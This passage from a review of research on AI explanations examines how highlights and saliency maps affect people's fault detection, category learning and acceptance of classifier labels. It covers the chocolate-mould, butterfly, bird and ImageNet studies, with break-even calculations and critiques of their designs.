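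This is not a reason to make highlights less reliable, because errors that are each more likely to mislead people may still do less harm overall if they are rare. But a test in which every highlight is right will show the full benefit of highlighting but not the harm from wrong highlights, and users who have learned to trust such a system are the most likely to be misled by a later error.

Müller and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that people with an automated aid tended to do worse than people without one when the aid was correct less than about 70% of the time. One reason is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms begin to ignore correct alarms as well.

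Maltz and Shinar similarly found that cues brought larger benefits in difficult tasks, but also more attentional tunnelling. In a 2008 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Müller and colleagues also review, prompts improved the performance of less able readers and worsened that of the most able. Correct prompts help good readers little, but wrong prompts can still make them miss a target.

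The shape of the mark also affects which targets people find. Krupinski and colleagues (1993) marked tumour areas in radiological images with full circles, dashed circles or pairs of vertical bars. Full circles helped people most with targets inside the mark, but also led them to miss more targets outside it. Müller and colleagues cite Warden's more recent experiment for the same conclusion, that the most effective cues carry the highest risk of overreliance.

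Highlights can also lead people to report targets that are not there. In the terrain studies, where a tree could be mistaken for a person, false alarms made observers more willing to report a target. This effect depends on the material, because a highlight can make a vague shape look suspicious but can hardly do the same to a smooth, intact chocolate bar.

### Two experiments with chocolate moulds

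Müller and colleagues chose the chocolate moulds because they contain nothing that could be mistaken for a fault. A fault, though hard to find, is therefore easy to recognise. People need little more than its location, so any effect of the box on performance should come mainly from its effect on the search.

Each of the two experiments had 30 participants, and nobody took part in both. The AI advice stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds before the mould appeared, and participants then had up to five seconds to decide. Everyone completed one block with AI advice alone and one with advice and boxes, and the order was balanced across participants. Participants were not told how often the AI or the boxes were right.

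The first experiment had 90 trials per block and used six types of fault. Participants overlooked about 4% of the air bubbles but 45% of the fractures. Some blocks had no AI support, and participants could call up a picture of the intact mould to compare. For the second experiment, Müller and colleagues removed both features, used only fractures and gave every bar the same lighting. They also increased each block to 150 trials: 70 correct detections, 35 correct rejections, and 15 each of misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights. In both experiments, two thirds of the moulds were faulty. The advice was right in 80% of trials, but advice and highlight were both right in only 70%.

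To measure the effect of a misplaced box, the researchers matched each trial that had one with a similar trial in the block without boxes. Participants received the same correct advice in both trials, that the mould was faulty. The figures for "misplaced highlight" with advice alone come from the matched trials without boxes.

The table shows the results with advice alone, then with advice and a box. For misses and correct rejections, no box appeared in either block, so "with box" means only that the person was using a system that could show one. A dagger marks a significant difference.

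| Outcome | Errors, Exp. 1 (%) | Errors, Exp. 2 (%) | Time, Exp. 1 (s) | Time, Exp. 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3 → 5.0† | 32.7 → 1.9† | 1.6 → 1.1† | 3.2 → 1.2† |
| Misplaced highlight | 17.2 → 27.4† | 29.3 → 54.1† | 1.6 → 1.7 | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| Miss | 23.3 → 25.9 | 43.1 → 50.9 | 1.6 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 3.0 |
| False alarm | 7.9 → 8.1 | 9.5 → 6.7 | 2.9 → 2.4† | 4.1 → 3.1† |
| Correct rejection | 1.9 → 1.1 | 2.8 → 2.2 | 2.6 → 2.3† | 3.7 → 3.5† |

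In Experiment 2, a correct box almost eliminated omission errors and saved two seconds. A misplaced box led people to overlook more than half of the faults, even though the AI had correctly flagged the mould as faulty. People still made fewer errors overall with boxes, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones.

In the eye-tracking data from Experiment 2, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. Misplaced boxes also reduced the share of trials in which participants looked at the fault from 74.9% to 53.6%. This 21.3-point drop is close to the 24.8-point rise in errors, so most of the additional errors probably came from people who never looked at the fault. Correct boxes raised the share from 73.5% to 93.9%. The differences in the first experiment were smaller but in the same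 directions, with misplaced boxes lowering the share from 85.8% to 75.5% and correct boxes raising it from 85.6% to 98.4%.

The eye movements also explain why misplaced boxes didn't make people faster. Participants searched less, but they spent the time they saved examining the empty box. An evaluation that measured only response time would have found no effect of misplaced boxes.

Both the benefit and the cost more than doubled from the first experiment to the second. The greater difficulty of the faults may explain this, although the researchers changed other things as well. A larger benefit is no surprise, because people had more errors left to avoid. The larger cost is less obvious, since people who find fewer faults by themselves have fewer to lose. In Experiment 1, participants found 82.8% of the faults on these trials without a box and 72.6% with a misplaced one, so they lost about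 12% of the faults they would otherwise have found:

$$1 - \frac{72.6}{82.8} \approx 0.12$$

In Experiment 2, the figures were 70.7% and 45.9%, a relative drop of about 35%. People therefore also gave up more of their own search when it was harder, so difficulty can increase the harm as well as the benefit.

There was no clear evidence that people took the absence of a box as proof that the mould was intact. When the AI missed a fault, errors rose in both experiments, but not significantly, and participants looked at the fault about as often as before. When the AI correctly showed no box, they passed intact moulds slightly faster. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box reassured people only after a long search without result, and that in about half of the misses they had already found the fault by then. The effect was much weaker than in the mammograms, perhaps because people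 can be more certain about a fault in chocolate than about a faint shadow in an X-ray image.

If Fok and Weld are right, people should make fewer commission errors when a false alarm comes with a box. The boxes did not significantly reduce these errors, but in Experiment 2 they helped participants reject a wrong "faulty" about a second sooner and cut their search of the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. Few people accepted false alarms even without boxes, so accuracy had little room to improve. These results and the harm from misplaced boxes are consistent with people checking the box, finding an intact bar and concluding that the AI is wrong.

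That conclusion would seem odd in other tasks. As Müller and colleagues point out, if an AI called a picture "dog" and the map marked the grass, nobody would decide that there was no dog. They would suspect that the map or the AI was wrong and look at the animal. One possible reason for the difference is that checking the AI's answer in the mould means searching dozens of bars, which participants can avoid by relying on the empty box. Another is that participants did not know that a correct answer can come with a wrong explanation, in which case better instructions should help. But the airport screeners knew about misplaced frames and still missed more knives, which suggests that effort is at least part of the reason.

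Few participants gave up searching altogether. Most looked at other parts of the mould before calling it okay, and their search times varied gradually, with no clear division between people who trusted the box and people who ignored it. No one appeared to accept the boxes blindly either. Someone who did would have answered "faulty" whenever a box appeared, and so would have answered quickly and correctly on every misplaced highlight without finding the actual fault.

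In Experiment 2, people using the box system overlooked faults about as often after a misplaced box (54.1%) as after the AI missed the fault completely (50.9%). With advice alone, the error rate was 29.3% when the advice was correct and 43.1% when the AI wrongly said "okay". The misplaced box therefore removed the advantage of having correct advice. If a classifier is usually right but its saliency maps often mark the wrong area, it may be better to show people only the answer.

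Some of these results may differ in a real factory. The participants came from a university's participant pool, and two thirds of the moulds they looked at were faulty. An inspector who sees one faulty mould in a thousand may expect to find no fault and search less from the start. However, Müller and colleagues note that a high share of faults is realistic when people review only the images the AI was uncertain about.

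### How many misplaced boxes cancel the benefit

The results of Experiment 2 make it possible to calculate when misplaced boxes would cancel the benefit of correct ones. Consider only the faulty moulds that the AI correctly calls faulty, and let $m$ be the share of these in which the box is misplaced. Correct boxes reduce errors by 30.8 percentage points and misplaced ones increase them by 24.8. The average reduction is zero when

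$$30.8(1-m) - 24.8m = 0, \qquad m = \frac{30.8}{30.8 + 24.8} \approx 0.55$$

People would overlook fewer faults with boxes than without as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. In the experiment, boxes were misplaced on 15 of the 85 moulds (about 18%), and the average reduction in overlooked faults across all 85 was 21 points. The same calculation for Experiment 1 gives a break-even share of 14.3/(14.3 + 10.2), or about 58%. The two shares are close because the benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones grew by similar factors between the experiments.

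The calculation assumes that the benefit of correct highlights and the harm from wrong ones stay the same when $m$ changes, but people rely on highlights less when they see more errors. It therefore doesn't justify using highlights that are wrong half of the time. At 55%, people would probably attend to the boxes much less than they did at 18%, and we don't know whether the benefit or the harm would shrink faster. The break-even share would be 15/20, or 75%, if the benefit fell to 15 points and the harm to 5, but only 25% if the benefit fell to 5 points and the harm to 15. Researchers would have to run the experiment at several levels of reliability to find the real figure.

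The calculation also assumes that the correct and misplaced boxes fall on equally difficult faults. This was true in the experiment, where the researchers placed the boxes by hand, but a real attribution method might mark obvious faults correctly and faint ones incorrectly. The correct boxes would then mostly mark faults that people would have found anyway, so the benefit would be smaller.

Finally, it leaves out intact moulds, on which the boxes saved time, and treats all missed faults as equally serious. A factory might accept a few more missed scratches for a faster line, but a hospital could not accept more missed tumours to save time.

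### From simulated highlights to computed maps

Most of the evidence on target detection comes from simulated highlights rather than computed saliency maps. Experimenters placed the boxes on the chocolate moulds and the frames on the bags. The mammography prompts came from real software, but they marked the software's own detections and did not explain a classifier's answer. People probably react to a box in much the same way whoever placed it, but simulations cannot show how often an attribution method marks the wrong place. A computed heatmap may also be less precise than a small box centred on the fault.

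A chess study by Puri and colleagues (2019) did use computed maps, from three attribution methods. One method helped players and two harmed them. Every piece on a chessboard is visible, so a player's difficulty is knowing which pieces decide the position. A map can direct the player's thinking by marking those pieces, but it may mislead the player if it marks others, as a misplaced box does in a visual search. Testing only one of the three methods could have suggested that saliency maps in general help chess players, or that they harm them.

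A heatmap may also affect a decision after someone has found the target. *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, a 2025 conference abstract by Müller, describes an experiment in which all the chocolate bars were faulty. Participants rated how severe each fault was and decided whether to keep the bar or throw it away. In half the trials, a heatmap marked the areas that had led an AI algorithm to classify the bar as faulty.

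The heatmaps had no overall effect because two opposite effects cancelled out. With a heatmap, participants threw away more bars when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer when it was smaller but more conspicuous. Perhaps they judged severity partly by the size of the coloured area, which would make a faint, extended fault look worse and a small, striking one look better. These effects appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. Inspectors who have to judge how serious a fault is should therefore have a display that lets them see the image without the heatmap, and they need to look at that image.

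## Learning to tell categories apart

In category learning, people study labelled examples and then classify new images without highlights. Highlights shown during study are therefore useful only if people learn something from them, ideally which feature separates the classes. In a search task, by contrast, a highlight just has to help the inspector see the fault.

A beginner who reads "Viceroy" under a picture of a butterfly can't tell from the label alone whether to remember the colour, the wing shape or the band across the wing. Roads, Mozer and Busey (2016), in *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*, divide visual expertise into knowing where to look and knowing how to use what one sees there. Each is hard to learn without the other, because people have to understand the task to pick out the relevant places, and have to find those places before they can practise using the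 information in them.

### What people can infer from a label

*Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning* (Hammer, Sloutsky and Grill-Spector, 2015) tested when this problem becomes serious. Sixty adults learned to sort invented creatures that varied in three features, such as body width, limb shape and horn thickness. Only one feature decided the category. On each trial, participants saw two creatures for 2.2 seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same category. A green or red square then showed whether the judgment was right.

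In the clear version, creatures from different categories differed only in the decisive feature, so a single pair was enough to identify it. In the ambiguous version, they also differed in one of the other two features, which varied from trial to trial. If $k$ of the three features remain possible after a trial, the feedback has provided this much information:

$$-\log_2\frac{k}{3}\ \text{bits}$$

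A clear pair provides 1.58 bits of information, and an ambiguous one provides 0.58. After an ambiguous pair, the learner needs at least one more pair, with a different second feature, to find the rule.

The researchers also varied the salience of the features, meaning the size of the physical differences between the creatures, without highlighting anything. When the differences were large, people learned equally well from clear and ambiguous feedback. When they were small, people with clear feedback needed more trials but eventually caught up, while people with ambiguous feedback stayed behind. Hammer and colleagues explain that people have to keep attending to a subtle feature to become sensitive to it, but have little reason to do so before they know that it matters. The statistical evidence for this interaction between salience and feedback was modest (p just under 0.05).

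A highlight on the decisive feature should work like clear feedback, because it also reduces the number of candidate features. The standard collection of bird photographs for this research has labels for 15 body parts. If two species differ in only one of them, a highlight on that part provides $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits of information. We therefore expect highlights to help most when classes differ subtly and in few places. But the learner must still work out whether the part's colour, shape or pattern matters, and may need practice to see the difference at all.

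### Why the test has no highlights

Studies of category learning usually have a training phase with feedback and a test phase without it. The test uses new images because people can remember individual pictures without learning what the class has in common. The leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues had a similar design, but it measured how often participants agreed with the classifier, whereas category learning studies measure how often they identify the true class.

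As in the leaf experiment, the test leaves out the highlights so that a map can't give away the answer. In one of the studies below, the maps for handwritten Chinese characters tended to mark the same part of the image for every example of a character. Someone who saw these maps during the test could have learned to answer "grass" whenever a certain corner was bright, without reading the character.

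### Butterflies, retinas and handwritten characters

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed teaching experiment with real saliency maps. The experiment simultaneously tested two ways to improve lessons: showing learners a map after each answer and choosing which images they see.

Their method for choosing images, called EXPLAIN, builds on an earlier one called STRICT. Both simulate a learner who sorts images by some rule, keeps the rule as long as it gives the right label, and may switch to another when it fails. The program tracks how likely the learner is to adopt each of 100 possible rules. Take the simplest case of two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A rule $h$ gives an image $x$ a score $h(x)$, whose sign is the rule's answer and whose size is its confidence. Whenever a rule gets an image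 wrong, the program multiplies the rule's weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h(x)y}}$$

A rule loses more weight when it makes a more confident mistake. With the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a rule that gives a score of −2 to an image of class 1 keeps 27% of its weight, while one that gives −0.2 keeps 48%. The program then builds the lesson one image at a time, adding the image that should reduce the simulated learner's errors the most.

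EXPLAIN adds two preferences. It favours images that resemble others of their class, because STRICT tended to pick odd examples, and it favours images whose saliency maps should be easy to read. It measures how hard a map is to read from the values $e(j)$ of its $J$ pixels, which lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{difficulty} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e(j)\log e(j)$$

A pixel with the value 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a pixel at 0.5 adds 0.35, so crisp maps count as easy and blurry ones as hard. The formula doesn't measure whether the map marks a useful feature, so a crisp map of the wrong wing spot scores as well as a crisp map of the right one.

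The maps came from Class Activation Mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and from ResNet18 networks trained separately on three collections:

- 2,224 photographs of five butterfly species, three of them easily confused
- 1,125 cross-sections of the retina that were normal or showed one of two kinds of disease
- 717 handwritten examples of three Chinese characters

About 40 online workers took part in each condition for each collection. They classified 20 teaching images and received feedback after each answer. Some saw only the correct label, while others also saw the map, which alternated with the image every half second. All the workers then classified 20 test images without feedback. The table gives the average percentage of correct test answers.

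| Images | Guessing | Random choice, label only | Random choice, label and map | STRICT, label only | EXPLAIN, label and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 20 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retinas | 33 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Characters | 33 | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

The two conditions with randomly chosen images test the maps most fairly, because they differ only in the feedback. The maps added 2 points for butterflies, 12 for retinas and 12 for characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, but we can estimate the effect of chance. Even if all learners were equally able, luck on a 20-question test would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the difference between two groups of 40 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The gain for butterflies is smaller than this, while the other two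 are almost five times as large. Real learners also differ in ability and effort, which makes the true standard errors larger, but the gains for retinas and characters are still unlikely to be luck.

Mac Aodha and colleagues attribute the good results for retinas partly to the quality of the maps, since the retinal images are well aligned and have no distracting background. The learners also knew least about retinas. Two of the five butterfly species were distinctive enough to recognise without a map, and many learners still confused the three similar species at the end.

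### Separating the map from the choice of images

For retinas, EXPLAIN beat random images with labels by 21 points, but much of this probably came from better examples. STRICT improved scores by almost 14 points without showing maps, which is more than the maps added to random images. Comparing EXPLAIN with STRICT doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because the two methods choose different images. Isolating it would require another group of learners who saw EXPLAIN's images with labels alone.

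On characters, learners taught with EXPLAIN did worse than those shown random images with maps, by more than 12 points. EXPLAIN's fourth teaching image was an unusual example of the same character as the third, and most learners got it wrong. Everyone in this condition saw the same sequence of images, so one unfortunate choice affected the whole group, whereas each learner in the random conditions saw a different sequence. Testing forty learners on one sequence can show how well that sequence works, but it provides little evidence about the method that produced it.

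Mac Aodha and colleagues then repeated the experiment with characters. They had 51 workers group the characters by appearance, and used these similarity judgements in place of the network's. They also inspected all 717 maps by hand and labelled 128 as bad because they didn't clearly mark the distinguishing parts. With both changes, EXPLAIN reached 65.4%, compared with 53.1% for STRICT with the same similarity judgements. We can't tell which change helped more, and the procedure was no longer automatic.

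The bad maps made up 18% of the collection, and nobody had removed them from the condition with random images and maps, so a learner there would have seen three or four among the 20 teaching images. Showing maps still improved scores by 12 points. Occasional bad maps may do less harm when people are learning categories than in a search task, where a single misplaced highlight can make someone miss the fault, because a learner sees several maps for each class and can notice one that doesn't fit.

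Some of the gains may have come from extra study time. All learners had to wait at least two seconds before continuing, but they could take longer, and an alternating display gives people a reason to do so. Researchers can rule this out by fixing the duration of the feedback.

### Marking the difference between two species

An ordinary saliency map for the class "cardinal" marks the regions that supported that class, which may be most of the bird, while a learner wants to know how a cardinal differs from a summer tanager. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, point out that Grad-CAM maps of birds typically cover most of the animal and change little between the most likely species.

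Goyal and colleagues tested an alternative in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019). Their method takes a photograph of each of two species and searches for a region in each photograph. It chooses the pair for which replacing the first region's features with the second's moves the network's answer furthest towards the second species. The learner sees both photographs with these regions marked. This is called a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have to be different for the answer to change.

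Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in short sessions, each with two bird species, nine training images and five test images. When they made a mistake in training, they learned that they were wrong and, in two of the three conditions, also saw either a Grad-CAM map or the counterfactual pair. They classified 71.1% of the test images correctly after training without explanations, 74.3% after training with Grad-CAM maps and 78.8% after training with counterfactual pairs.

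The students each completed about six sessions, giving roughly 800 test answers in total. If these were split evenly among the conditions, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be about 4 points, or more if each student's answers were similar across sessions. The 3-point gain from Grad-CAM is therefore compatible with no effect or with a gain of 10 points. The advantage of the counterfactual pairs over no explanation also fell short of the usual 95% confidence level, at 87%. Feedback with highlights appeared only after mistakes, so learners who did well from the start saw few highlights, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

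The marked regions were also not always easy to compare. They lay on the bird in 97% of cases, but on the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. In one example, the method matched the head of one bird with the long legs of another.

Wang and Vasconcelos compute the difference between two species by combining three maps. The first, $a$, marks the evidence for the correct species, and the second, $b$, marks the evidence for the alternative. The third, $s$, marks the areas that make the classification easy. For each area of the image, they calculate

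$$d = a \times (b_{\max} - b) \times s$$

where $b_{\max}$ is the highest value in the second map. An area gets a high value only if it supports the correct species, does not support the alternative and makes the classification easy. These invented numbers for a cardinal show how it works:

| Area | $a$ (cardinal) | $b$ (tanager) | $b_{\max} - b$ | $s$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
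| Wing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Branch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

An ordinary map for "cardinal" would mark the head and the wing about equally, while the combined map marks only the head. The same calculation with the species swapped marks the matching area on a photograph of a tanager. In an automated test with labelled body parts, *SCOUT* (2020) showed that combined maps located the distinguishing parts better than ordinary maps, with a greater advantage for similar species.

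To test the method on people, Wang and Vasconcelos chose two warblers that vary a lot within each species and that colour alone doesn't separate. In a first test with 20 images, all participants answered "don't know". They then studied ten pairs of birds in which everything outside the highlighted regions was darkened, and finally classified 20 images without highlights. Other participants studied pairs with randomly chosen regions, without knowing that these were random, or pairs in which the whole image was lit. The average scores were:

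- 95% after the computed regions
- 77% after the fully lit images
- 60% after the random regions

Learners shown random regions did 17 points worse than those who saw the whole image, so highlights that help must do more than make people concentrate on a small area. But the loss is hard to interpret, because darkening the rest of the image made the right places harder to see as well as drawing attention to the wrong ones. Outlining a random region instead would show how much harm comes from misdirected attention alone.

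The 18-point advantage over fully lit images is large, but the description of the experiment gives neither the number of participants nor a significance test. *SCOUT* had already reported the same experiment with the same figures, so the two reports count as one result. No group saw ordinary saliency maps, so the experiment supports marking the difference between two species, but someone who plans to teach with Grad-CAM can't expect the same gain.

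### Do people keep looking in the right place?

None of these teaching studies tracked where people looked, so they don't show whether learners had changed how they inspect an image. Roads and colleagues tested this with pairs of fingerprints. They made highlights from recordings of where experts had looked while comparing the prints. A red spot flashed where an expert had looked first, and as soon as the learner looked at it, the spot moved to the expert's next position.

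Twelve beginners followed such sequences on eight pairs of prints, eight times each. Before and after this training, they freely inspected these pairs and eight others for ten seconds each. Their eye movements became more like those of experts on the trained pairs and on the new ones. A second group of twelve followed the eye movements of novices and showed no such change, so familiarity with the prints was not enough to produce it.

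A third group followed eye movements that an expert had made on a different pair of prints. These movements missed the fine details that experts use to identify a print, but still fell mostly on the central area where the ridges form their overall pattern. This group's eye movements also became more like those of experts, and the change was not significantly smaller than in the first group. The training may therefore have taught people little more than to look at the center of a print, although with twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

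Saliency maps could have the same limitation. If they mark the head of almost every bird, as Achtibat and colleagues observed, a learner may learn to look at the head without learning which detail of it to compare.

Roads and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the prints matched, because 26 of their 28 pairs did. We therefore don't know whether the new way of looking made anyone more accurate. Combining their eye tracking with the accuracy tests from the teaching studies would show whether learners who come to look in the right place also classify better.

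### Delayed tests and misleading maps

These teaching studies tested learners in the same session as the training. An advantage after a few minutes may disappear within a week, and it could reverse if people without highlights remember a feature better because they had to find it themselves. Goh's luggage screeners did better than the control group after losing their highlights, which is encouraging, but they too were searching for targets. Teachers would want a second test, days later, with images the learners haven't seen.

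The studies also provide little evidence about what people learn from a network that relies on the wrong feature. Mac Aodha and colleagues computed each map for the correct class and removed training images that their best simple classifier misclassified. Without such a check, a teaching system could present a false label and a map that supports it.

A network can also give the right label for a bad reason. Suppose that most photographs of one butterfly species show it on a purple flower, and the network has learned to use the flower. Its maps would then consistently mark the flower. People can't learn a consistent rule from maps that mark random regions, because the regions change from picture to picture, but they could learn to look for the flower, and that rule would work on most of the training images.

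The usual test may not reveal whether learners are relying on the flower in the background rather than the butterfly. Mac Aodha and colleagues used 80% of each collection for teaching and the rest for testing, so any link between species and background would be present in both parts. Learners who relied on the flower would get good scores, and the maps would seem to have taught them well. Newer networks make fewer mistakes than the ResNet18 and VGG-16 used in these studies, but they could also be using the flower, even if they are highly accurate on such a collection. Researchers can check for this by testing learners on butterflies photographed elsewhere, for example on plain museum trays.

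## Classifying everyday objects, similar species and faces

A learner who studies twenty butterfly images with saliency maps can compare the maps and work out what separates the species. Someone classifying a single image has just one map, usually together with the AI's answer. That map can improve the decision only if it gives useful information that the image and the answer don't.

Saliency maps seldom help people classify everyday objects, tell similar species apart or judge people's ages from their faces. Müller found that the maps helped less often in image-focused tasks than in AI-focused ones, and the experiments on objects, species and faces suggest some reasons. People recognise everyday objects without help, and they may not know what a marked feature implies about a species or an age.

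### Accepting or rejecting the AI's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people notice when a classifier is wrong. Participants saw an image, the label that a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence in that label, and then accepted or rejected the label. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

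- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of the image that gives the label the highest confidence
- a map of the most conspicuous object, from a separate network that had no information about the classifier
- three photographs from the predicted class that the classifier treated as most similar to the image

The main study had 320 participants without special expertise. 161 of them judged images from ImageNet, where about half of the 1,000 classes are man-made things, and 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each of the ten groups had 30 to 35 people, and each person judged 30 test images. Before every image, all participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it, so even the group without explanations had some idea of what a lorikeet or a Gordon setter looks like.

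The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered in ways that people would hardly notice but that made the classifier mislabel them. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Nguyen and colleagues give averages for all images and for the natural ones, and the adversarial columns are calculated from those two averages.

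| Shown with label and confidence | Objects, natural | Objects, adversarial | Dogs, natural | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2 | 71 | 58.3 | 68 |
| Grad-CAM | 73.9 | 70 | 58.5 | 65 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.4 | 75 | 55.7 | 59 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.3 | 72 | 58.9 | 67 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.6 | 75 | 56.7 | 58 |

Guessing would give 50% on the natural images. For objects, scores over all images did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map. People scored almost the same with Grad-CAM (72.6%) as without any explanation (72.4%), and significantly higher with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM.

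The heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the classifier had named it correctly. In one image, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet. Grad-CAM marked the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. The similar photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a participant could see that the label was wrong.

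For the correctly labelled images, Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each map matched a box that people had drawn around the object. This match correlated only weakly with whether participants made the right decision (the highest correlation was 0.22), and participants were often right even when the map largely missed the object.

For dogs, no explanation improved the overall score. Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs made it significantly worse. The heatmaps usually marked a large part of the dog's body without picking out the detail that separates two breeds. The photographs could mislead people too, because the classifier's wrong label was often a breed that looks almost identical to the right one.

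The researchers repeated the object task with 11 machine learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar photographs. No expert worked without an explanation, so the result can't show whether Grad-CAM helped. However, knowing how the method works didn't give these experts an obvious advantage over laypeople.

### More agreement without better judgement

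Useful explanations should make people accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones. On the natural dog images, Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of correct labels from 75.1% without an explanation to 79.0%, but it raised acceptance of wrong labels more, from 58.3% to 67.5%. Grad-CAM raised acceptance of correct labels by 2.7 points and of wrong labels by 2.2, so people told them apart about as well as they did without an explanation.

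Whether this extra agreement raises or lowers the average score depends on how often the classifier is right. With Extremal Perturbation, people gained 3.9 points on correct labels and lost 9.2 on wrong ones. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the images, the average change in points is

$$3.9a - 9.2(1-a) = 13.1a - 9.2$$

The map has no effect on people's scores when $a$, the share of labels that are correct, is about 0.70. It lowered scores on the natural set, where half the labels were correct. If people reacted in the same way to a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the map would raise their score by 2.6 points, from about 72% to 74%. But they would still accept two thirds of the wrong labels, and they would score 90% if they simply accepted every label.

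This matters when applying the results to newer classifiers. ResNet-34 labeled only 73% of ImageNet images correctly, and later networks make fewer mistakes. A study with a more accurate network could find that maps help simply because people who agree with the network are right more often. To rule this out, researchers have to report the results for correct and wrong labels separately.

Something similar may explain the most favourable result for maps in the study. Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult images and classifier errors, so they also estimated how people would do on an ordinary mix of natural ImageNet images. They sorted the images into six kinds, according to whether the label was right and how hard it was to judge. If $r_k$ is the share of kind $k$ in the ordinary mix and $c_k$ is people's accuracy on it, the estimate is

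$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} r_k c_k$$

By this estimate, people were right 84.8% of the time without an explanation and 88.8% of the time with Grad-CAM. The classifier alone reached 80.8% with a rule that accepts a label if the confidence is at least 55%. The maps therefore seem to add 4 percentage points to the accuracy people achieve with the AI's label and confidence.

Nearly all of this gain comes from images that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 92.2% of these labels without a map and 98.0% with Grad-CAM. The other five kinds of image account for at most about half a percentage point, because they were too rare or Grad-CAM made too little difference to them. Each percentage comes from about 100 answers, so the gain depends mainly on people wrongly rejecting 8 labels without a map and 2 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due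 to chance.

If Grad-CAM does raise acceptance of correct labels, it may do so by reassuring people who would otherwise doubt them. But a map of the most conspicuous object, which contained no information about the classifier, also raised acceptance of correct labels, to 95.7%. People did no better with Grad-CAM (59.4%) than without it (60.8%) on images the classifier had mislabelled.

The estimate for dogs was less favourable. People with confidence scores did worse than the simple confidence rule (81.1%), with or without heatmaps. Only those who saw similar photographs did slightly better, at 82.9%. This reverses the earlier result for photographs because they made people more willing to accept labels, and the ordinary mix contains many more correct ones.

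### Choosing between classes without names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) removed the class names so that people would use the explanations instead of their own knowledge, which would have made the task trivial for everyday objects. Each of their 19 studies had 50 online participants, and some of the studies tested Grad-CAM on photographs of 200 bird species or on ImageNet.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when these are wrong. Participants did believe most of the wrong predictions, but no group rated predictions without an explanation, so we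 can't tell how much of this trust came from the maps.

The distinction task is harder to solve by simply trusting the AI. Participants saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each possible class, and had to choose the map for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also had to say which class the AI had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM, as percentages of correct answers.

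| Images | AI's prediction | Found the correct class | Found the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Correct | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Birds | Wrong | 26.4 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet | Correct | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 30.0 | 35.6 |

The 71.2% for birds is almost three times the rate for guessing, but perhaps people picked the map that looked most convincing, and this map tended to belong to the class the AI had chosen. When the AI was right, its choice was also the correct class, and people found it about equally often whether they were asked for the correct class or the AI's choice. When the AI was wrong, they still found its choice more than half of the time but were hardly better than chance at finding the correct species.

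A comparison with the AI's own answer puts the success in perspective. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the bird photographs, people who choose by the maps will find the correct species with probability

$$0.712a + 0.264(1-a) = 0.264 + 0.448a$$

This is higher than $a$ only if the AI is right less than 48% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, a person would be right more often by ignoring the maps and accepting its answer.

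Kim and colleagues compared their results with guessing because people without class names or maps would have had no basis for choosing. This is a sensible baseline for testing whether maps of different classes look different. In ordinary use, however, people see the name of the predicted class, and doing better than chance among four unnamed options doesn't show what a map adds to that name.

Comparisons with random segments can create a similar impression of success. Suppose people see only a small part of each photograph, and they name 80% of the animals when an attribution method selects the part but 30% when a random part of the same size is shown. These invented figures would show that the method finds informative parts. But people who see the whole photograph, which includes those parts, might name 99%. In the warbler experiment by Wang and Vasconcelos, too, the advantage of the computed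 regions over random regions was about twice their advantage over fully lit images.

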